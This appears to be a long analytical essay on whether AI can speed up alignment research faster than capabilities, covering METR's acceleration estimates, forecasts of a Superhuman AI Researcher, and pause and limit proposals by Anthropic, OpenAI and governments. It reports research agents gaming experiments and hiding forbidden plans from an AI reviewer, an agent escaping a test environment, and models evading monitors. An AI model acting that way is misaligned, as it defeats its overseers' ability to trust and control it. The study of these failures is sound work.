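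Wen and colleagues expect designing good measures to become the main bottleneck, and that work may be harder to hand over to AI. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people were still pivotal, especially for coming up with ideas. The agents in the August study didn't need human ideas, but they already had human-made benchmarks to work towards.

Those agents would have no score to improve if a fault were too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The August study suggests training an AI to predict the faults of the next generation of models from those of earlier generations. This might work for faults that develop gradually, but it seems less likely to work for the faults that matter most for takeover, which appear only when a model becomes capable of something new, such as deceiving its monitors.

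Harder faults also take longer to study. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for several days, nobody can test 150 remedies for it in half an hour each. AI has therefore come closest to replacing researchers on problems where each attempt is quick and a program can judge the result. It has hardly begun to replace them in conceptual work, where even people struggle to tell good research from bad.

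### AI that checks other AI's research

People can't inspect thousands of experiments, so they already rely on AI for some of the checking. In the August study, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before the experiment could start. Another compared the code with a short paper that the agent had to write before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

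A separate monitor checked for cheating after the runs and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 per cent). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A few tried to hide from the AI reviewer that their plan was forbidden. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating.

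The rate is encouragingly low, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and according to the study, an AI more intent on its score could behave much worse. Working in teams may add to the problem, since Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Both of its studies of automated alignment research used teams.

It is also unclear how much cheating the monitors missed. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a test called HackBench, in which an agent has to locate the cheating in a piece of research, and current agents don't do this well enough. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final decision about whether each suspected case was cheating.

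## Does AI speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up capabilities?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argued that AI would speed up alignment and capabilities research together. Well before AI could double the pace of AI research, he expected it to contribute in small ways by generating ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes. By the time it could double that pace, he expected it to greatly speed up alignment research too.

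Christiano argued that AI will probably improve AI through ordinary research and development, as people do, and will get better at it gradually. He was responding to a scenario in which each AI quickly builds a better one, so that AI becomes dangerous before it can help alignment researchers. If the same systems speed up both alignment and capabilities research, self-improvement doesn't by itself determine which finishes first. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that the problem remains, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI would.

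The opposing view is that the ability to take over could arrive in a jump, leaving little time when AI is useful for alignment but not yet dangerous. Yudkowsky expects sharp gains, partly by analogy with the evolution of primates. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky applies the analogy poorly. He argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training should weed out systems that hide their abilities. He also expects that an AI that can design nanomachinery will have predecessors that did something slightly less impressive.

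A jump could still happen without any AI hiding its abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best AI scores 100 and improves by 10 per cent a month, while a new kind of AI scores 10 and doubles every month. The new kind looks unimportant for three months, then overtakes the old one in the fourth, 160 to 146, and scores 640 two months later. Gradual progress can also have sudden consequences when all that matters is whether an attack succeeds. For example, OpenAI's models went from never breaking into AISI's hardest simulated network to doing so in every completed run.

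### How much faster would alignment research have to go?

A simple model shows what Christiano's argument can and can't establish. Let *A* be the years of alignment work left and *C* the years of capability work left before AI could take over, both at today's pace. If AI makes alignment research *a* times faster and capability research *c* times faster, alignment comes first only if

*A* / *a* < *C* / *c*

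or, equivalently, if *a* / *c* is greater than *A* / *C*.

Suppose that without any speed-up, alignment would take six years and capabilities three, so alignment would arrive three years too late. If AI makes both fields four times faster, alignment takes 18 months and capabilities take nine, so alignment is still nine months late. To arrive first, alignment has to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities. Equal speed-ups are therefore reassuring only if alignment would have come first without them.

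The biggest gap in the model is that nobody knows *A*. Christiano wrote that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, because society has put very little effort into it. On a pessimistic view like Yudkowsky's, *A* may be so large that no realistic difference between the speed-ups would matter.

The ratio between the speed-ups still matters to someone who is unsure. Suppose *C* is 3 and *A* is equally likely to be 1, 4, 10 or 30. With equal speed-ups, alignment comes first in one of the four cases. It comes first in two cases if alignment speeds up twice as much as capabilities, and in three if it speeds up four times as much.

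The model also assumes constant speed-ups, but they will probably grow as AI improves. Alignment research then falls further behind if it gets AI help later than capability research does. Suppose AI makes capability research twice as fast for a year and four times as fast after that. Three years of capability work would then take 15 months. If alignment researchers got the same help six months later, they would complete only two years of work in those 15 months.

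### How much is AI speeding up capabilities?

Developers have given very different answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration overall. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

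At the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been using the term loosely, to mean any help with designing, training and debugging models. The situation may also have changed within weeks. The article gives no figure for the speed-up.

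The most detailed estimate concerns Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with the company's data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

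The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

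That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

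Anthropic's own estimates were similar but sounded lower in public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. In a confidential version of its report, the company gave a central estimate only slightly under 2x and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

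*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the change, AI's share is a factor of about 1.7 if the contributions multiply, or 1.8 if they add.

The estimates of *c* for late 2026 range from about 1 at Google DeepMind to about 1.7 at Anthropic. Anthropic is close to the point where Christiano expected AI to be greatly speeding up alignment research.

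### Faster researchers and faster progress

Making researchers three times as fast doesn't make the whole field three times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used the example of Anthropic, where contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model estimates that their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

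To get from there to the speed of the field, Kwa uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed-up of the field = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, the field moves about 1.8 times faster when researchers work 2.8 times faster, and twice as fast when they work 3.5 times faster.

Kwa lists several reasons why an eightfold increase in code may overstate the gain. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and researchers may ask it for things they would not have bothered to write themselves, such as an elaborate chart of a project's dependencies. His central estimate of the researchers' speed-up in July was about 2.5 times.

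In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speedup, perhaps making researchers ten times faster. Capabilities grow because companies use more training compute and researchers find better methods. If methods supplied half of past growth and only methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods supplied two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

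Cotra then assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so the researchers' speed-up must be the square of the methods' speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she estimates that researchers are sped up four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of twelve times.

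The staff's figure may be unreliable. In a METR trial in 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026) concluded in May that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

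### Has anyone measured the speed-up in alignment?

There seems to be no comparable estimate for alignment research. Anthropic's figure for code covers everyone who contributes to the company's software, and METR's assessment is about how fast models become more capable. AI agents have found fixes for measurable faults in small models faster than human researchers did, but such work is only one part of alignment research.

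Alignment has no equivalent of the capability index. A company can plot its models' scores on that index over several years and see whether capabilities are improving faster. Rising scores on honesty tests are harder to interpret, because models may have learned to recognise the tests.

Measuring how fast alignment researchers work would help only a little. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguished between how long tasks take (speed) and how much the results are worth to a team (value). AI can raise speed more than value if people fill their time with tasks that AI does well but that weren't worth doing before. An alignment team that uses AI to run ten times as many experiments on a familiar benchmark may produce less than ten times as much value.

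Controlled trials avoid some of these problems but have others. METR (2026) said in February that its trial with software developers was probably underestimating the benefits of AI, because it was missing some of the tasks and people that AI helps most. Researchers could run a similar trial for alignment by timing how long teams with and without AI take to find a fault that somebody has planted in a model. The result would be weak evidence of how much AI speeds up conceptual work, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

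So the most important number in the model is missing. Christiano's prediction could be right, but the evidence that AI has nearly doubled the pace at one laboratory bears only on its claim about capabilities.

### Staff, money and computing power

Alignment is a small field. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that safety, which it defined more broadly than alignment, made up about 2 per cent of published AI research. Both figures are old for such a fast-moving field. They may also overstate how much work addresses the main difficulties of alignment, because Christiano thought in 2022 that many projects meant to help with alignment made no progress on them.

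Developers rarely publish how they divide their money and computing power between alignment and capabilities research. OpenAI was unusually specific when it promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it.

The time alignment would take at today's pace, *A*, already reflects today's shortage of people and computers, so a small share doesn't by itself mean that *a* is smaller than *c*. That depends on how the shares change from now on.

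AI makes it much easier to shift research effort towards alignment. Training a good human researcher takes years, but a company can move computing power from one group of AI agents to another in an afternoon. Raising alignment's share of a company's research computing from 5 to 10 per cent would double the computing available for alignment and cut what is left for everything else by about a twentieth. In the example where alignment research had to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities research, this decision could make up a large part of the difference.

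The shift would probably provide less than the full doubling. Cotra points out that ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done as one. The same may apply to agents, particularly if they all pursue similar ideas or wait for the same few people to judge the results. A company would also have to be willing to make the shift when it could use all of that computing power to compete.

### What could make the speed-ups differ?

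The difference most likely to hold alignment research back is that its results are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. For 90 per cent reliability, the tasks would have to be more like hours or days long. Capabilities research includes a lot of easily checked work that needs few new ideas, such as making training code run faster without changing its results, and alignment research includes less.

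But ease of measurement affects the estimates of *c* too. METR's doubling is for well-specified tasks, and Lorica notes that it's unclear how far the result applies to messier work. If taking over requires skills that are hard to measure, such as holding an organisation together while opponents try to break it up, *C* may be shrinking more slowly than the index suggests. It could also be shrinking faster, because the index provides little evidence about those skills. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that even the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

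Reliance on human judgement could hold alignment back just as much. How much depends on whether a large number of experiments can make up for a shortage of judgement, and Kwa's model of coding can be adapted to show this. Suppose AI makes a share *β* of the work *g* times faster and doesn't help with the rest. If researchers divide their time sensibly, their total speed-up is

[*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1 / (*σ* − 1))

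where *σ* measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes *g*^*β*. Now suppose half of alignment research consists of running experiments, which AI makes 100 times faster, and the other half consists of deciding what they mean.

| How well can experiments replace judgement? | Total speed-up |
|---|---|
| Not at all (*σ* = 0) | 2.0 |
| With difficulty (*σ* = 0.5) | 3.3 |
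| Fairly easily (*σ* = 1) | 10 |

Kwa thinks the increase in code at Anthropic rules out values of *σ* much below 0.5 for AI research there, because lower values would mean that researchers spend implausibly little time on code. No such evidence exists for alignment. Capabilities research also needs judgement, and Kwa notes that in April Anthropic described its acceleration as concentrated in engineering, with less in research judgement. But capabilities researchers can find out fairly quickly whether they judged well.

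AI may speed up alignment research more than capabilities research because alignment depends less on computing power. Many alignment experiments use small models and finish within an hour, while capabilities researchers often have to test an idea at a larger scale to know whether it works. Suppose AI makes researchers in both fields ten times faster. If researchers and computing power matter equally for finding better capability methods, as Cotra assumes, those methods improve about 3.2 times as fast. If researchers count for 80 per cent in alignment, that field advances about 6.3 times as fast. Capabilities also grow through training compute, which doesn't speed up in this example, so alignment's advantage over capabilities as a whole would be larger.

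This advantage disappears if AI helps alignment researchers much less than it helps capabilities researchers. If it makes alignment researchers only three times as fast, their field moves about 2.4 times as fast. Some alignment work also needs the largest models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on the system people are worried about.

Some research serves both fields. Stopping AI agents from cheating in experiments makes them safer and also more useful for building the next AI system. Better AI in turn gives alignment researchers better assistants and more realistic faults to study. In the model, shared research improves alignment's chances of coming first only if it removes a larger fraction of the remaining alignment work than of the remaining capability work. Suppose a discovery saves each field a year, so that *A* falls from 6 to 5 and *C* from 3 to 2. Alignment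 now needs to speed up 2.5 times as much as capabilities, where before it needed twice as much.

### How much time is left?

METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect very capable AI much sooner. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will exist, which is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

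They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend. "Research taste" here means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each gain on the capability index speeds up research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
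| Staff's self-reported speed-up keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's assessment or on what Anthropic and its staff say about their own work, so one error could shift several of them. The February date is also questionable because, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up by November a less than 4 per cent chance. When something that unlikely seems to happen, the model or the measurement may be wrong, and the group acknowledges that it hasn't worked out where its model failed.

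AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved in both directions within a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), published in August, projected only that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends continued.

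Cotra reaches an even earlier date. If AI speeds up research, and the resulting AI speeds it up further, extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive. Its weakness is that it assumes nothing else becomes scarce, such as computing power for experiments or ideas that are still easy to find. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the short timeline believable but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. Google DeepMind's October finding is a reason to take these possibilities seriously, since a trend at one company may not hold for the whole industry.

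These forecasts all estimate how soon AI will become more capable, not how long alignment will take. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. But a Superhuman AI Researcher could also do alignment research on a large scale. The group gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks, presumably including strategy and persuasion, before 2028. If superhuman researchers arrive in mid-2027 and this more capable AI follows by the end of the year, people will have about six months in between to get alignment research from the superhuman researchers.

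## Can developers or governments change which comes first?

Developers and governments can try to lengthen the period in which AI is good enough for alignment research but not yet able to take over. They can delay new capabilities, let alignment researchers use each new model first, or limit strong models to short, narrow tasks that offer little practice at gaining power.

Restricting models to short tasks would still allow a lot of alignment research, because many experiments take only hours. But companies already sell agents that run all day, and short tasks can be dangerous too. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in little more than five hours. A time limit therefore does more to stop an AI from building up influence over years than to stop hacking. The main proposals of late 2026 are about delaying capabilities and who may use a new model first.

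### Stopping with a small lead

A careful developer that is only a few weeks or months ahead of its rivals might still be able to do a great deal of alignment research. It would keep advancing at their pace until its AI was very good at research and further progress would bring a serious risk of takeover. Then it would stop and use all its computers for alignment research until its rivals caught up.

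The plan relies on running a huge number of copies of the AI. As a rough illustration, suppose the computers that trained a model can run enough copies to write 20 million tokens a second, and that 100 tokens equal one second of a good researcher's work. The copies would then do 200,000 seconds of research every second. Because they work around the clock and a person works about a third of the day, they would match 600,000 full-time researchers, or 60,000 if a second of research takes 1,000 tokens. Nobody knows how many tokens it really takes, and alignment research would speed up far less than these numbers imply, because experiments take time and people have to check the results.

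When a developer pauses matters as much as how long the pause lasts, because a pause yields more alignment research once AI can speed that research up. If AI makes the research only ten times faster, a six-week pause yields 60 weeks of work at the ordinary pace. If AI gives no speed-up, the same pause yields six weeks.

This seems to favour waiting for better AI, but a developer that waits may miss its chance. In the invented example below, a pause comes too late if the AI is already out of control or a rival has caught up.

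| Start of a six-week pause | Speed-up | Weeks of work | Chance that it isn't too late | Average weeks of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| In three months | 4 | 24 | 90% | 21.6 |
| In six months | 8 | 48 | 40% | 19.2 |

Pausing in three months produces the most research on average. But the averages understate the danger of waiting, because a developer that waits too long may lose not only the research but also control of its AI.

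A developer that pauses alone can use up its lead only once, so it has to choose when to pause. If all the leading developers paused together, none would fall behind the others, and they could pause now and pause again later.

Sixty weeks of work may also be far too little. If alignment would take six years at today's pace, as in the earlier example, sixty weeks is about a fifth of what is needed. Even at ten times today's pace, the full six years of work would take about 31 weeks, which is longer than most developers' leads.

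*Superalignment*, a 2024 essay by a researcher who had worked with OpenAI's team of that name, gives a reason to stop fairly early. It compares supervising the first somewhat superhuman systems to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and supervising a true superintelligence to a first grader trying to do the same. The decision about whether to stop could also be confusing. In the essay's example, a developer's automated researchers report good alignment scores that nobody fully trusts, and China has just stolen the model, which would wipe out the lead at once.

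### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), he announced some first steps.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

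Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

The promise lets Anthropic use the new model for alignment research immediately. If the previous model makes research in both fields four times faster and the new one makes it six times faster, alignment researchers can do 12 weeks of work during the wait while capability researchers do eight. Without the wait, both groups would do 12. But the alignment researchers would be relying on a model that people have had little time to examine.

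In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because staff can keep looking for better training methods and improving existing models during the delay, and pretraining can use what they have learned when it starts in January.

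A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's model.

| Measure | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI that surpasses top experts | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
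| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's and the last is Gould and Bostock's. All the estimates assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout, and Lifland warns that his medians are very uncertain. The two sets aren't independent evidence, since they come from the same model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

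By these estimates, the six-week delay looks much less useful than the six-week pause in the earlier example. Even if AI made alignment research ten times faster, three extra days would add only a month of work rather than 60 weeks. The delay may still be worthwhile if it stops somebody from stealing the next model.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using a public statement as cover, somebody inside would probably expose it.

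### OpenAI's proposed limits

A delay of fixed length ends whether or not anyone has made progress on alignment. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers instead agree on "common limits" to capability and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable.

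The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Its logarithm is also called the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives that token a probability of 50 per cent has a log-perplexity of 0.69, and better predictions lower the number. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

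*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's models have been improving faster at predicting a set of the company's own code. Their log-perplexity on that code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and relax the limits as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They said that OpenAI had paused training and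 testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". So a leading developer can pause such work, at least briefly, when it is alarmed enough.

### How should developers measure capability?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

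Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

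Companies could also evade the limit with very little effort by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some real text. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones.

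Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned AI. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore slow capabilities but also make alignment harder.

Even an honest comparison between companies is difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity. For example, if a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 25 per cent, the log-perplexity is 1.39. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each 50 per cent, the log-perplexity is 0.69, although it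 has predicted the word equally well. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily create a shared test.

Kaplan proposes that developers also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring seems especially relevant, because people can't safely use an AI for alignment research once they can't tell what it is doing.

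A limit may also create what forecasters call an overhang, in which companies keep discovering better training methods but can't use them. When the limit ends, or one company breaks it, capabilities could rise very quickly to nearly where they would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues want to limit research on pretraining methods too. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later burst of progress.

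### A US ban and a British agreement

Governments can bind companies that would never slow down voluntarily. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI.

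If Congress passed the bill and the government enforced it, takeover by an American superintelligence would be much less likely in the near future. But a broad ban on precursors might also outlaw the systems that are best at alignment research, leaving more of the work to people. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban might let AI keep working on alignment, though legislators would have to decide how to treat research that advances both alignment and self-improvement.

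The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of these would directly delay capabilities, but independent checks could make a later agreement to pause easier to reach by helping countries confirm that their rivals have paused. The timing is a problem because Lifland and his colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down.

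### Would rivals carry on?

A developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example of how a company that stops while its rivals continue can make a good outcome less likely. Suppose a careful company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that things will go well if it builds superintelligence quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping and letting the rival win would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

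The answer changes if a pause might persuade others to join. If a joint pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, stopping first is better as long as the chance that rivals follow is above about 57 per cent. That condition is hard for a company acting alone to meet, but easier if the law applies to every American developer and the government is negotiating with China at the same time.

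Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would want the US to resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind, and to try to slow China down by other means. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

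The size of the lead justifies a pause of some months better than one of several years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement.

### Does alignment research need the stronger model?

A pause could also hold back the AI meant to do the alignment research. Anthropic's agents seemed to need less human guidance in August 2026 than in April, partly because the underlying model was better. Some faults may appear only in more capable systems, so researchers with weaker models couldn't study them.

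However, developers would still have their best existing model during a pause, and researchers rarely discover everything a model can do in its first few weeks. Developers could also advance in small steps, stopping after each one to use the new model for alignment research and look for new faults. This would give them some of the benefits of a stronger model without a large jump to capabilities they haven't studied.

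Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become Superhuman AI Researchers through other kinds of training. If so, alignment researchers could still get excellent help from AI under a limit on pretraining, but the limit wouldn't stop anyone from using the same AI to build something more dangerous.

### Should developers stop altogether?

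The hope that AI will solve alignment can become a reason to hurry. Nobody knows how much work is left, and nobody has used AI to solve a problem like this. A company that expects its next model to solve alignment may feel little need to stop before building it. If the model then fails, the company may have a more dangerous system and less time to solve the problem.

Supporters of the plan can reply that people would still be free to stop if the research went badly. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But the company would be judging its own main business, possibly using research by the AI it wants to sell. An outside body enforcing milestones chosen in advance would be a stronger safeguard. This is one reason to prefer Pachocki's approach over a fixed delay, provided that somebody fills in the details his approach is missing.

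Other critics think developers shouldn't take the gamble at all. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. He had described Amodei's September proposal as slowing down to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he thought 85 would have been more accurate.

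Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November Paul Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, although he has long been among the more optimistic researchers about getting useful alignment work from AI.

Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and that people would lose enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases. Some people also fear that a halt would never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a very long halt is unlikely, because people won't forget about a technology that could do them so much good. She compares people with this fear to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

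Grace's reply seems right about the danger of stopping for too long, but it doesn't answer Amodei's fear that some countries wouldn't stop at all. A halt would also need to last a long time if alignment turns out to be hard. If the remaining work would take six years without AI, researchers could finish it in two by using existing models that made them three times faster. Allowing this would shorten the halt, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was secretly using the same models to improve capabilities.

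The faster AI improves, the sooner a halt would have to start. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. He argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during that acceleration, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He therefore urges campaigners to focus on AI companies and the California government, and to turn to Congress or the White House if a much more serious incident occurs. He also wants independent researchers to start measuring how companies divide their computing power, because verifying a pause in capabilities research requires knowing how that power is used.
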